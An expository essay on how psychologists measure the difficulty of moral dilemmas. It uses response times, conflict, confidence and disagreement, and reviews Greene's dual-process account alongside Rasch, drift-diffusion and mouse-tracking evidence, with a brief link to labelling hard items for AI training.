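# Empirical markers of difficulty in moral judgment and what they indicate

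## What makes a moral question hard, and four ways of measuring it

People find some moral questions harder than others. To measure how hard a question is, psychologists put it to a group and record how long each person takes to answer, whether the person feels pulled towards two answers, how confident the person is afterwards, and how much the group disagrees. Each of these is a marker of difficulty, a measurable sign that a question is hard. Markers are fairly easy to collect but much harder to interpret. A slow answer may mean that the question takes a lot of thinking, that there are strong reasons on both sides, that no answer is right, or that the question is badly written.

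A standard hard case is the footbridge dilemma. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless it is stopped. You are standing on a footbridge over the tracks, next to a large stranger, and the only way to save the five is to push him off. He will die, but his body will stop the trolley. Should you push him? *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (Greene et al., 2001) reports that most people say no. The study took the dilemma from moral philosophy and used fMRI to scan people's brains as they considered it.

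Refusing to push is called the deontological response because it follows a rule or duty, such as not killing, even when breaking the rule would give a better outcome. Pushing is called the consequentialist response, or "utilitarian" in many psychology papers, because it favours the better overall outcome. Both labels describe the answers people give, and a person who would push the stranger need not hold any moral theory.

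A useful comparison is the same case without the trolley, where you could push the stranger off the bridge because he is blocking your photograph. This is about as clear as moral questions get.

Response time is the number of seconds between the end of the question and the answer. A researcher would expect almost everyone to answer the photograph case as soon as they have understood the sentence. The footbridge case should take longer, at least for people who give the five lives some thought. The contrast is clearest in the conflict between responses. In the photograph case, the rule against killing and the concern for outcomes both forbid the push, while in the footbridge case they recommend opposite acts. A researcher can identify this conflict from the text of the dilemma, but to find out whether a given person feels it, the researcher has to ask, or watch for a hand that starts towards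 one button and ends at the other. Researchers usually measure confidence with a rating after the answer, say from 0 to 100. Ratings for the photograph should cluster near the top, while those for the footbridge should range from quite sure to not sure at all.

Disagreement can only be measured across a group. One simple measure is controversy, the share of raters who gave the minority verdict, which runs from 0 (consensus) to 0.5 (an even split). If 2 people in 100 approve of the push for the photograph and 20 in 100 approve of it on the footbridge, the controversy scores are 0.02 and 0.20. These numbers are invented, but real verdicts are also lopsided, which is already a reason to doubt that the four markers will agree. Greene (2009) remarked in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction* that the footbridge dilemma sets two considerations firmly against each other,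 yet other dilemmas split people more reliably. A ranking by controversy would therefore put this famous hard case below some obscure ones.

### Three readings of a hard question

Suppose a marker does show that an item (one question, dilemma or scenario) is hard. It could be hard in at least three ways.

One kind of difficulty is cognitive, meaning that an answer exists but finding it takes effort or skill. Suppose a clinic has twelve doses of a drug and more patients than it can treat, and everyone agrees that it should save as many people as it can. Patients with one strain of a disease need two doses each, and half of those treated survive. Patients with another strain need three doses each, and nine in ten survive. If the clinic treats only two-dose patients, it can treat six and expect three to survive. If it treats only three-dose patients, it can treat four and expect 3.6 to survive,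 and no mixture of the two groups does as well. The clinic should therefore treat only three-dose patients. Treating more people may be the tempting answer, but simple arithmetic is enough to show that it is wrong.

In a value conflict, a question is hard because there are strong moral reasons on both sides, and calculation doesn't help. *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures* (Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues, 2020) gives some examples other than trolley problems: whether to abort a fetus to save the mother, whether to test products on live animals to prevent possible harm to consumers, and whether to risk civilian lives to end a war sooner. Someone could know every relevant fact about the animals and the consumers and still feel torn. The question may still have an answer, because the reasons on one side may outweigh those on the other. A person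 may come to see that they do, but the outweighed reasons remain.

A moral question is indeterminate when there is no fact about which answer is right, as opposed to a fact that nobody has found. For example, a four-year-old is too young to refuse a life-saving operation, and we can assume that a seventeen-year-old is old enough. The answer changes somewhere between those ages, but perhaps not on any particular day, and for a child in the middle it may be neither true nor false that her refusal should stand. (Some philosophers think that a sharp line always exists and we just can't find it, which would make this example a case of ignorance.) A related idea is that two options may be impossible to rank, either because they are incomparable or because they have what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls parity, meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equal.

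The footbridge dilemma could fall under any of these headings. A philosopher who thinks careful argument settles it will call it cognitively difficult, another will say it is a conflict between two weighty duties, and a third may doubt that there is anything to settle. All three would expect some people to answer slowly.

The difference matters in practice for AI research. Developers train language models partly on examples that people have labelled with the right answer, and people cannot reliably label the hardest questions. Even in physics, people with or studying for a PhD can get as many as 40% of sufficiently specialised problems wrong (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*). One way round this is to train a model only on easy items, where the labels are trustworthy, and see how well it does on hard ones. How well it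 does is called easy-to-hard generalization, and measuring it requires a scale of difficulty. For science and mathematics questions, Hase and colleagues could use school grade, experts' ratings or the number of reasoning steps in a solution. Moral dilemmas have no school grade, so the markers are the obvious substitute. The senses of "hard" that Hase and colleagues list include taking longer, being less certain, and disagreement among people with similar expertise. But they count disagreement only if the people who disagree still agree that the question has an objective solution, and with moral questions they often don't. If a hard item is cognitively difficult, it has a correct label, and a test on it works as it would in physics. If value conflict makes it hard, any label depends on somebody's weighing of the reasons, which may not be the right one. If the item is indeterminate, a model's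 score on it shows only whether the model agreed with whoever wrote the label.

### What else can move a marker

Before anyone chooses among the three readings, some duller explanations need ruling out, and the footbridge is exposed to most of them.

A moral question can seem hard because the reader is unsure of the facts. Readers of the trolley dilemma are told that the stranger's body will stop the trolley, but a reader may doubt this and hesitate, even with no doubt about the ethics. Philosophers call this empirical uncertainty and distinguish it from normative uncertainty, which is doubt about how to evaluate a situation once the facts are known. A confidence rating alone does not separate the two.

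Wording can cause similar problems. Greene introduced the dilemma by asking whether you "ought" to push the stranger, but participants in the scanner chose between "appropriate" and "inappropriate". A person might think pushing is permissible but not obligatory, or obligatory but not "appropriate". Two people with the same moral view can then press different buttons, and the researcher will count that as a disagreement.

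Differences in length between scenarios mainly distort response time. A trolley dilemma that describes a bridge, six potential victims and what would stop the trolley takes longer to read than a sentence about a photograph. If timing starts when the text appears, some of the difference in response time is reading time. Starting the timer when people reach the end of the text helps, although they may still be working out where everyone is in a complicated story.

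Careless raters push the markers in different directions. Someone who clicks at random to finish a paid survey answers quickly, which makes the item look easy, and adds to the disagreement, which makes it look hard. Indifference is harder to spot, because a rater who reads carefully but has no preference between the answers may report low confidence and may answer differently next week, much like a rater who is torn.

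A forced choice makes this last confusion worse. Patil and colleagues point out that the usual dilemmas put the deontological and consequentialist responses at opposite ends of a single scale, although the inclinations behind them may vary independently. Someone who cares a great deal about the five and is horrified at the thought of pushing may end up near the middle of the scale. Someone who cares little about either may end up there too, even though the dilemma is agonising for the first person and barely troubles the second.

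### One person's difficulty and a population's split

Response time, felt conflict and confidence all describe an individual, even if researchers then average them over many people, whereas disagreement describes only a group. A question can therefore divide a population even if nobody finds it hard. If researchers ask 100 people about a long-running political dispute, 50 might say yes at once and with complete confidence, while the other 50 say no just as quickly and confidently. Controversy would be at its maximum of 0.5, but the other markers would indicate an easy question. People can also agree on a question that they all find hard. Everybody might agonise over whether to report a close friend's crime and in the end report it, which would give a controversy score of zero.

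When people answer a moral question only once, an even split could mean either that the population is divided or that its members are wavering. Suppose there are two groups of 100 people. In the wavering group, each person is so torn that they have a 0.5 probability of saying yes. In the divided group, half the people always say yes and half always say no. Both groups are expected to split about 50 to 50. If everyone answers again without simply repeating what they remember saying, about 50 people in the wavering group will switch, and nobody in the divided group will. Most datasets of moral judgments that record one answer from each rater can't be used to distinguish these cases. The distinction matters for a difficulty scale because there are two firm views to learn from in the divided group and none in the wavering group.

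### From a marker back to its cause

Reverse inference is reasoning from a marker back to whatever usually produces it, such as concluding that people were in conflict because they were slow and conflict slows people down. Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, criticise its use in research that treats quick choices as intuitive ones. They argue that response times also vary for other reasons, such as how easy it is to tell the options apart. A person who finds one option far better than the other will tend to choose fast, whether or not intuition is at work, and a person who finds them about equally good will tend to choose slowly.

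Some made-up arithmetic shows how badly the backward step can go. Suppose a researcher has 100 moral items, of which 20 involve a real value conflict, and suppose that conflict is a strong cause of slowness, so that 16 of those 20 are slow. Among the other 80 items, 24 are slow too, because the text is long, or a fact is missing, or the options are hard to tell apart. That makes 40 slow items, and only 16 of them, or 40%, involve a conflict. The general form of this is Bayes' rule,

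P(conflict | slow) = P(slow | conflict) × P(conflict) / P(slow),

and the trouble lies in the denominator, which counts slow items of every origin. Knowing that 80% of conflicts are slow tells you little until you also know how common conflicts are and how often everything else is slow.

The answers are also ambiguous. A person who approves of pushing the stranger may have reasoned harder about the five lives, or may recoil less from harming somebody. Patil and colleagues treat these as separate possibilities that the choice alone cannot distinguish.

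### Greene's dual-process account

The most influential explanation of such answers is the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process account. It holds that fast, automatic emotional responses drive typically deontological judgments, such as refusing to push the stranger, while slower, controlled reasoning drives typically consequentialist ones. The account originated in two brain-imaging studies. In the first, from 2001, nine people in each of two experiments judged 60 dilemmas while a scanner recorded their brain activity. Some dilemmas were "personal", like the footbridge or a case of stealing one person's organs to give to five others. Others were "impersonal", like hitting a switch that sends the trolley onto a side track, where it kills one person instead of five, which most people accept. Brain areas that earlier research had associated with emotion were more active during the personal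 dilemmas. People also took longer to answer "appropriate" to these dilemmas than "inappropriate". Greene had predicted this by analogy with the Stroop task, in which people struggle to name the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in green. He reasoned that to approve of the push, a person has to answer against an automatic reaction. In the second study, *The Neural Bases of Cognitive Conflict and Control in Moral Judgment*, Greene, Nystrom and colleagues (2004) found that people used areas associated with abstract reasoning and cognitive control to resolve difficult personal dilemmas. Several frontal and parietal areas were more active when the answer was consequentialist.

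On this account, a long response time before a consequentialist answer to a case like the footbridge would indicate that the person's reasoning overcame an emotional reaction. That inference was less secure than it looked in 2001. Neuroscientists now connect most of those "emotional" areas with imagining scenes that are not present, so activity there is weaker evidence of emotion. Greene conceded in 2009 that the original difference in response times was an artefact of the choice of dilemmas, though he defended the account on other evidence. Later reanalyses have tested the claim about speed on much more data. De Neys raises a broader objection in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*. He criticises the common assumption that intuition and deliberation each produce a kind of answer that the other cannot. If people can also intuit that five deaths are worse than one, some will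 want to push the stranger straight away, and their response times will be poor evidence of how much they reasoned.

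## Response times: 26 data sets on moral dilemmas reanalysed

On Greene's account, people should take longer over the consequentialist response than the deontological one, because they reach it by reasoning past an automatic reaction. In many experiments they do. But people tend to be slow to give any answer they rarely give, and in cases like the footbridge the consequentialist response is usually the rare one. Someone who refuses in nine out of ten such dilemmas will probably hesitate before saying yes in the tenth, whether or not she has an emotional reaction to overcome.

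A fairer test would compare response times when a person is equally likely to give either answer to a dilemma. Greene's account, at least in the form psychologists call the sequential two-system model, implies that consequentialist responses should be slower even then, because some of them come from correcting an initial inclination to refuse. On the rival conflict model, the rule and the outcome compete from the outset and neither has a head start, so the two answers should take equally long. Greene never claimed that reasoning waits until intuition has finished, and the sequential prediction doesn't require it to. If both begin at once but intuition builds up faster, consequentialist responses should still be slower.

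Participants usually answer each dilemma only once, and a single answer isn't enough to determine a probability. In *Use of a Rasch model to predict response times*, Baron, Gürçay and colleagues (2012) therefore estimated the probabilities with a model from educational testing.

### People and dilemmas on one scale

The Rasch model gives each person a score A and each item a score D. In a school test, A is the pupil's ability, D is the question's difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between them. Baron and colleagues arbitrarily treated the consequentialist response as the correct one, which gives

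P(consequentialist) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(A − D))).

A person with A = 1 gives the consequentialist response with probability 0.73 on a dilemma with D = 0, where the gap is 1. The probability is 0.5 on a dilemma with D = 1 and 0.12 on one with D = 3.

"Difficulty" (D) here means resistance to the consequentialist response, and "ability" (A) means only a tendency to give that response. When a dilemma has a very high D, almost everybody refuses, probably without much trouble. Baron and colleagues note that they could have counted the deontological response as correct, which would have reversed both scales. A dilemma is hard in the ordinary sense when A and D are close together, so that the person could go either way.

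Hardness in this sense depends on both the person and the item. Suppose, using invented scores, that the footbridge has D = 2 and the case of switching the trolley onto a side track has D = −1. Someone with A = 2 is evenly balanced on the footbridge and has a 0.95 probability of approving the switch. Someone with A = −1 is evenly balanced on the switch and has a 0.05 probability of approving the push. The case that is hard for one of them is easy for the other. Baron and colleagues found this pattern in real response times, with low-A people taking longer on the "easier" dilemmas and high-A people taking longer on the "harder" ones.

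An even split among the participants is little evidence of doubt in any one person, so looking for dilemmas that split them evenly, though simpler, is a poor substitute for the model. If half the participants have A = 3 and half have A = −3, a dilemma with D = 0 will divide them 50 to 50. This is the divided population of the previous section, with a controversy of 0.5. Hardly anyone in it is in doubt, since each person is about 95% likely to give their usual answer.

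The model is crude because it places everyone on a single dimension and treats whatever it can't predict about a person's answers as chance. Its users concede that its simple assumptions are surely false, but they expect the errors to be worst at the extremes, and the test of Greene's account depends on the middle of the range.

In the five data sets that Baron and colleagues analysed, response times were longest where A and D matched, and at that point the two answers generally took equally long. One data set showed the lag that the sequential model predicts, but with only five data sets it was hard to tell whether that result was due to chance.

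### From 5 data sets to 26

In 2017 two of the same researchers repeated the analysis on 26 data sets, most with about ten dilemmas per condition. Many of the dilemmas are based on Greene's original set. In one, you can kill a worker by dropping a cinder block on his head before he accidentally sets off an explosive that would bring down a building and kill many others. Others were meant to be more realistic, such as whether to set small fires in a redwood forest to keep a larger fire from spreading. In all of these the consequentialist response requires you to act, so a person who just dislikes intervening will seem to be following rules. Some of the newer dilemmas avoid this by making both options acts, such as whether to lie or tell the truth under oath when lying is the only way to save an innocent person from conviction.

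None of the original experimenters collected their data to compare the sequential model with the conflict model, so journals are less likely to have selected the studies because their results favoured one model.

For each data set, the two researchers estimated A and D and then fitted a regression to the logarithm of response time:

log(time) = b₀ + b₁(A − D) + b₂U + b₃(A − D)U,

where U is 1 for a consequentialist response and −1 for a deontological one. The coefficient to watch is b₂. When A equals D, the terms with b₁ and b₃ vanish, and any remaining difference in speed between the two answers has to come from b₂. The sequential model predicts that it is positive, and the conflict model predicts zero. The coefficient b₃ captures the tendency for likely answers to be quick: as A − D rises, consequentialist responses should speed up and deontological ones should slow down. The remaining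 coefficient, b₁, shows whether people become slower in general as A − D rises, whichever answer they give.

The average of b₂ across the data sets was 0.0008, with a 95% interval from −0.017 to 0.019. Even at the top of that interval, consequentialist responses would take only a few per cent longer at the point of equal probability. Estimates were positive in some experiments and negative in others, and they varied more than chance would explain (p = 0.017). With one outlier removed, the variation was consistent with chance (p = 0.216). A researcher who ran the outlying experiment could therefore have reported support for the sequential model in good faith.

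The estimate of b₃ was large and in the expected direction. More surprisingly, b₁ was also positive, at 0.015 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.026). Consequentialist responses were therefore somewhat slower overall, even though they were no slower at the point where the theories disagree.

To find out why, the researchers separated people's scores from the dilemmas' scores. The slowing came from the people, as those who gave more consequentialist responses were slower (coefficient 0.065, p = 0.029) whichever answer they chose. The effect of the dilemmas' scores (D) was close to zero (0.006, p = 0.396).

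Harder dilemmas could still take longer despite that last figure, because D measures resistance to one answer. People should be quick both on dilemmas that nearly everyone accepts and on dilemmas that nearly everyone rejects, and slower on those in between. A straight line fitted to response times that rise and then fall can be flat.

People who favour better outcomes may be slower even when they refuse because they are more reflective in general. Baron, Scott and colleagues (2015), in *Why Does the Cognitive Reflection Test (Sometimes) Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, found that long response times and high accuracy on logic and arithmetic problems both predicted consequentialist judgments. The link held even for problems with no tempting wrong answer, so it can't depend on people catching and correcting a first intuition. Perhaps reflective people questioned the rules they grew up with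 years before the experiment. If so, their slowness is a general trait and reveals little about how they reached any particular verdict.

### Why indifference is slow

The Rasch model gives the probability of an answer but not how long the answer takes. To model response times, the researchers used the drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978 to explain memory retrieval and which psychologists now use for many quick choices between two options.

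The model starts with a running total of evidence, somewhere between an upper threshold for "yes" and a lower one for "no". At each moment, a steady push in one direction and some random noise change the total by a small amount. The steady push, called the drift rate (v), represents how strongly the considerations favour one answer on balance. When the total reaches a threshold, the person gives the corresponding answer. The response time is the time taken to reach the threshold plus the time spent reading the text and pressing the button.

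A strong drift soon carries the total to one threshold. When the drift is weak, noise moves the total back and forth, and it may take a while to reach either threshold. If the total starts halfway between the thresholds, at distance b from each, and the noise has a variance of 1 per second, then the chance of a "yes" with drift v is 1/(1 + exp(−2bv)). The mean decision time is (b/v) × tanh(bv), which approaches b² as v approaches zero. With b = 2, a person with no drift takes 4 seconds on average and says yes half the time. With a drift of 0.5 she takes about 3 seconds and says yes 88% of the time, and with a drift of 1.5 she takes 1.3 seconds and almost always says yes.

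The drift-diffusion formula for the probability of a "yes" has the same shape as the Rasch formula. If the drift rate v is proportional to A − D and the thresholds are fixed, the two models predict the same choices, and the drift-diffusion model also predicts that response times are longest where A equals D.

This simple version, though, wrongly predicts that a person's rare answers take exactly as long as her common ones. The researchers fixed this by letting the drift vary from one trial to the next. A person who usually favours the rule will then give a consequentialist response mainly on trials where the drift towards the rule happens to be weak, and those trials are slow. The model can therefore explain why she hesitates before an unusual answer without assuming an override.

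They also had to move the thresholds further apart for higher values of A − D, to reproduce the general slowness of people who give consequentialist responses. A person whose thresholds are further apart needs more evidence before answering. In this model, then, an answer may be slow because the considerations are nearly balanced or because the person is cautious.

The evidence for the model is modest. The researchers had too little data to fit it to individual people, so they tried several sets of parameters in simulations until one reproduced the main features of the pooled results, including the peak near A = D. They found no benefit from shifting the starting point towards one threshold, which would represent a bias towards that answer. But *Why moral judgments change across variations of trolley-like problems* presents a different computational model, which predicts both the choice and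 its speed and uses a bias parameter to explain why people's choices change between trolley cases. So it isn't settled which parts of the process differ between dilemmas. The prediction that people decide slowly when they are nearly indifferent has much broader support, some of it from experiments that don't involve trolley problems.

### Fast selfishness and fast generosity

Economists and psychologists have had much the same argument about whether people are intuitively selfish. Krajbich and colleagues illustrate the problem with a choice between drinks. Suppose one experimenter offers people good ales and cheap bourbons, and another offers cheap ales and good bourbons. The first will find that people choose ale faster, and the second that they choose bourbon faster. If both take speed as a sign of intuition, they will reach opposite conclusions about which drink people intuitively prefer,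 even though their results differ only because they offered different drinks.

The same thing happened in a game where 25 people each made 70 choices between keeping more money and giving more to somebody else. The median selfish choice took about 2.8 seconds and the median generous one 3.1. This doesn't necessarily mean that selfishness is intuitive, because people chose selfishly 64% of the time, so selfish options were more often the clear favourites. When Krajbich and colleagues estimated how much each person valued each option and compared choices where the favourite led by a similar margin, the difference in speed was no longer significant. People who made selfish and generous choices about equally often also showed almost no difference, as with moral dilemmas at A = D.

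Krajbich and colleagues could even create a difference in response times by leaving out questions. In another experiment, 41 people chose between $25 immediately and the same amount or more later. Over all 216 questions, people took about the same time to choose either option. When the researchers kept only the 140 questions where the immediate money was relatively attractive, people chose it about a tenth of a second faster than the later money.

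In their most direct test, Krajbich and colleagues had 175 people play a public-goods game at three rates of return. In this game, members of a group of four decide how much of their money to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally, so a contribution costs the giver money and benefits the others. If generosity were intuitive, the faster half of the players should have contributed more at every rate.

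| Return to each member per unit contributed | Average contribution | Faster half | Slower half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 43% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% |

Faster players gave less than slower players when giving was expensive and more when it was cheap. The difference at the middle rate was not statistically significant. An earlier study by Rand, Greene and Nowak had used this rate, found that faster players gave more, and concluded that cooperation is intuitive.

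David Rand later helped to revise that interpretation. In *Fast but not intuitive, slow but not reflective*, Evans, Dillon and Rand (2015) ran seven studies of similar games and found that response times follow an inverted U, with people who gave very little or a great deal deciding faster than those who gave something in between. Making people more conflicted lengthened response times and made intermediate contributions more common. People who were encouraged to rely on intuition gave more, but they felt no less conflicted and their decisions were no more extreme. If reflection were the source of the conflict, reducing reflection should have made people feel less conflicted and made their decisions more extreme.

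A moral judgment about a stranger on a bridge may work differently from these choices, which were about money and involved real payments. But the moral data have the same two features: response times peak near indifference, and neither answer is slower at the peak. Researchers who tracked the mouse pointer during moral dilemmas also found that people changed their minds roughly equally often in each direction.

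### Making people think more, or less

This evidence about deliberation is indirect. A more direct test is to change how much people deliberate and see whether their answers change. If consequentialist responses depend on slow reasoning, people should give fewer of them when rushed and more when they have time to think.

A 2024 meta-analysis combined 68 studies, with 14,003 participants, that tried to change how much people relied on intuition or reasoning in sacrificial dilemmas, where harming some people would save others. Some experiments imposed a cognitive load, for example by having people memorise a pattern of dots while they judged. Others tired or stressed people beforehand, which psychologists call depletion. Induction experiments prompted people to reason or to trust their intuition, often just by telling them to. The rest set a time limit or forced a delay.

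The pooled effect was g = 0.06 (95% interval 0.00 to 0.12, p = 0.057), where g is the difference between the groups in standard deviations and is positive if deliberation goes with consequentialist responses. This effect is tiny. If you picked one person from each group at random, the one with more opportunity to deliberate would give the more consequentialist judgment about 52% of the time.

A p-value of 0.057 is close to the usual cut-off, and a defender of Greene's account could reasonably say that the effect is small but real. The narrower analyses give some help to both sides:

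- Greene has argued that only "personal" dilemmas like the footbridge are a proper test. With those alone, the effect was 0.03 (−0.06 to 0.13), and for studies that used only personal dilemmas on which people substantially disagree, it was 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14).
- Twelve studies allowed a separate estimate of people's consequentialist inclinations, so that a weaker commitment to rules wouldn't count as a stronger concern for outcomes. The effect was 0.11 (−0.01 to 0.23).
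- Some studies checked that their manipulation had worked, usually by comparing response times. Among those where the check succeeded, the effect was 0.11 (0.01 to 0.21), which is significant.
- Small studies with results against the theory were suspiciously scarce. One standard correction for this brought the overall effect to −0.02, and another to −0.11, though the latter method tends to overcorrect.

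The result for successful manipulations is the best evidence here for Greene's theory, since an experiment that fails to change how much people think can't test it. But this is one of many subgroups, and its studies did not differ significantly from the others. Experiments that combined several methods, which ought to be the strongest, gave a small effect in the opposite direction to the one the theory predicts.

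Opposite effects may also cancel out in the average. When Trémolière and Bonnefon varied the number of lives at stake, cognitive load and time pressure made consequentialist responses less common if the killing would save a few people, but seemed to make them more common if it would save a great many. Perhaps people under pressure attend to whatever is most striking, such as a large number of lives.

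### The case for two processes

Greene's 2009 concession covered only his own early response times. In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow*, Greene (2023) accepts that neither answer is reliably faster and proposes dropping the claim about speed. He still thinks there are two processes, and his main evidence comes from people with brain damage. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, who have weakened emotional responses, are far more likely to approve of sacrificing one person to save several. Patients with damage to the hippocampus or to part of the amygdala are less likely to approve. Greene argues that opposite effects from damage in different places would be surprising if one process produced both answers.

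On his revised account, the deontological response comes from a feeling attached directly to an act such as pushing. The consequentialist response comes from representing what the act would lead to, which can be quick when the comparison is five lives against one. Across eight studies, Patil and colleagues report, people who reasoned better and thought more reflectively tended to prefer consequentialist solutions, but were no more or less concerned about harm than other people.

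I think this reply is a good defence of the two-process view, but if both processes are quick, researchers can't use response times to tell which one produced an answer.

Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016), in *Rethinking fast and slow*, defend response times more directly. They agree that it is a fallacy to label slow answers deliberative, and point out that many dual-process theorists had already said so. They suggest that people start to deliberate when they notice a conflict between two of their intuitions. In an experiment they cite, people read, for example, about a man from a group made up almost entirely of nurses whose description sounded more like a doctor. Most people went with the description, but they took around 5 seconds longer than when the description and the group suggested the same job. People who went with the group were also slower.

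Pennycook and colleagues acknowledge that a drift-diffusion model also predicts a delay when two considerations conflict, but they think a further result favours their account. Making the proportions in the group less lopsided reduced the delay for people who went with the description, but didn't affect the times of people who went with the proportions. This is hard to explain with a simple model in which only the balance of evidence matters. The result doesn't show that slow moral answers are reasoned ones, but it does mean that conflict and deliberation may occur together, so evidence that a slow person was in conflict doesn't rule out that she was also thinking.

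Quinlan and Cohen (2025) make a more radical criticism in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*. They argue that researchers who classify every answer as consequentialist or deontological have already assumed that people reason in one of those ways and make no mistakes. An even split might instead come from people answering at random. The criticism also applies to the Rasch analysis, because someone who answers at random has a 0.5 probability of giving either answer on every dilemma and so looks like someone who is always torn.

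### What a slow answer leaves open

Response times help to distinguish random clickers, who tend to be fast, from people who are torn, who tend to be slow. They can also help to separate the wavering group of the previous section from the divided one, since wavering people should take longer. If a researcher allows for reading time and each person's usual pace, a slow answer is reasonable evidence that the person had no strong preference on balance.

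The drift rate is a net quantity, so in the simple model two strong obligations that nearly cancel out can produce the same response times as not caring either way. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs to ask how strongly the person feels about each side.

A slow answer also does not show whether the question has a right answer. In the case of the clinic with twelve doses, one person may spend a minute on the arithmetic and get it right, while another says at once that the clinic should treat as many patients as possible and gets it wrong. The question is cognitively difficult for both, but only one of them is slow. A third person, who spends a minute on whether a child of eleven may refuse an operation, could be facing a conflict of values or a question with no determinate answer, and the response time would not distinguish between the two.

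How people's answers change with extra time is more informative. More thought should move people towards the correct answer on the clinic question, but the 2024 meta-analysis found that it barely moves them in either direction on sacrificial dilemmas. This is some reason to doubt that those dilemmas are hard in the way that the clinic question is, although a few minutes in a laboratory may be too little time for anyone to work out whether to push the stranger.

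A ranking of moral questions by response time also depends on whose times it uses. Participants with scores around 2 on the Rasch scale would rank the footbridge above the switch, while those with scores around −1 would give the reverse order. A ranking based on the average of the two groups might not describe what either finds hard.

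## Conflict between rule-based and outcome-based answers

To tell whether someone who answers slowly is torn or indifferent, researchers need a measure of conflict that doesn't depend on response time or on how many other people disagree with that person. Many experiments lack such a measure. Psychologists often label dilemmas "high-conflict" or "low-conflict", but they don't all sort them the same way.

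### Sorting dilemmas by their text or by the answers

Some researchers classify dilemmas by what the text describes. Suter and Hertwig (2011) counted a dilemma as high-conflict if the agent uses personal force to harm someone and intends the harm, as in the footbridge case, and as low-conflict if the agent uses personal force but the harm is only a side effect. People condemn an act most strongly when it combines personal force with intent, so they should be most reluctant to accept such an act for the sake of a better outcome. Under time pressure, people gave fewer consequentialist responses to the high-conflict dilemmas but not to the others.

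Cummins and Cummins (2012), in *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, instead sorted dilemmas by how people answered them. They reasoned that if two systems in a person's mind produce opposite answers, the person will need time to decide, and different people will decide differently. They therefore called a dilemma high-conflict if people took a long time to decide and split nearly evenly, and low-conflict if people answered quickly and in the same way. They gave 20 dilemmas to 189 students, about half of whom had no time limit. The untimed students' answers to some of the dilemmas show how the sorting worked.

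| Dilemma | Personal force and intended harm | Approved | Mean decision time | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge | both | 15% | 3.1 s | low conflict |
| Crying baby | both | 40% | 6.4 s | high conflict |
| Modified lifeboat | both | 67% | 3.7 s | moderate |
| Cancer toddler | neither | 52% | 7.4 s | high conflict |
| Donation | neither | 67% | 7.6 s | none |
| Trolley with a switch | neither | 80% | 4.2 s | low conflict |

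Researchers who sort dilemmas by their text treat the footbridge as a model high-conflict case, but here it is a low-conflict one. One of the slowest and most divisive dilemmas was "cancer toddler", in which you can save five railway workers by sending a runaway train towards your own terminally ill child. It involves no personal force, and the child's death is a side effect. Neither personal force nor whether the death was a means or a side effect predicted how people answered or how long they took. If anything, people were quicker when a dilemma involved both personal force and death as a means (4.3 seconds) than when it involved neither (6.2 seconds).

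Across the 20 dilemmas, the more controversial ones usually took longer to decide (the correlation with mean decision time, calculated from the published averages, is about 0.73). But the lifeboat and donation dilemmas split the students in the same proportions, even though one took twice as long as the other. Cummins and Cummins could not place donation or two other dilemmas in any category. Eighteen of the dilemmas came from an earlier study by Greene. Approval rates in the two groups of participants correlated closely (r = 0.95), but decision times correlated much less (r = 0.47). A dilemma may therefore count as high-conflict in one sample but not in another.

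The other students had an average of 4.4 seconds to decide, plus two more after a warning. They gave fewer consequentialist responses to the high-conflict dilemmas, as Greene's account predicts, but also to the dilemmas in which most people approve of acting. People in a hurry may just tend to say no, so Cummins and Cummins tested this by asking 65 more students for one answer within six seconds and another at leisure. Half of them had to say whether it was appropriate to *refuse* to act, which made "no" the consequentialist response. The second answers were more consequentialist than the first only for the high-conflict dilemmas, however the question was worded.

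The high-conflict category is defined by slow answers and an even split, so it would be circular to treat these as evidence that people felt conflict and needed time to resolve it. Anything that slows people down and divides them, including a confusing story, will put a dilemma in that category. Cummins and Cummins avoid this circularity when they compare their categories with features of the text, because that comparison could fail, as it did.

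The sorting may also explain part of the result about time pressure. On the S-shaped curve of the Rasch model, a push towards refusal that lowers approval from 50% to 38% in one dilemma would lower it from 5% to 3% in another. Dilemmas that researchers choose for their even splits will therefore show larger effects of almost any treatment, whether or not respondents are in conflict.

### Following the cursor

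Koop (2013), in *An assessment of the temporal dynamics of moral decisions*, looked for conflict in people's mouse movements. Participants read a dilemma and clicked a box at the bottom of the screen. The proposed act then appeared, with "yes" and "no" in the upper corners, and a computer recorded the pointer's position 100 times a second until they clicked an answer. Someone who feels drawn to the answer they don't choose should follow a more curved path, or start towards one corner and turn back.

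Koop's measurements of each path included its average distance from a straight line to the chosen answer and the number of times the pointer switched between moving left and moving right. The most useful measurement for his purpose was how often the pointer crossed the midline of the screen. He counted each crossing as a reversal of preference.

Under the sequential model, people who approve of the push should first move toward "no" and then switch to "yes", while those who refuse should move more or less directly to "no". Reversals should therefore be common before consequentialist responses to personal dilemmas and rare before deontological ones. Koop tested this in two experiments, with 91 and 96 students, and found no such pattern.

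| Average midline crossings | Before consequentialist responses | Before deontological responses |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, personal dilemmas | 0.94 | 1.03 |
| First experiment, impersonal dilemmas | 1.07 | 0.95 |
| Second experiment, personal dilemmas | 1.31 | 1.57 |
| Second experiment, impersonal dilemmas | 1.35 | 1.52 |

None of the differences in the first experiment was significant. In the second, people reversed more often before deontological responses, contrary to the prediction. Koop warns against making much of this, because the effect largely disappears when he removes a few dilemmas that nearly everyone resolved in favour of the better outcome. It also fits the general tendency to hesitate before a rare answer, since deontological responses were rarer in that experiment. Gürçay and Baron (2017), in *Challenges for the sequential two-system model of moral judgement*,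 repeated the mouse-tracking and found the roughly equal switching in each direction mentioned earlier. If intuition always favoured the rule and reasoning always corrected it, most switches would be from the rule-based answer to the outcome-based one.

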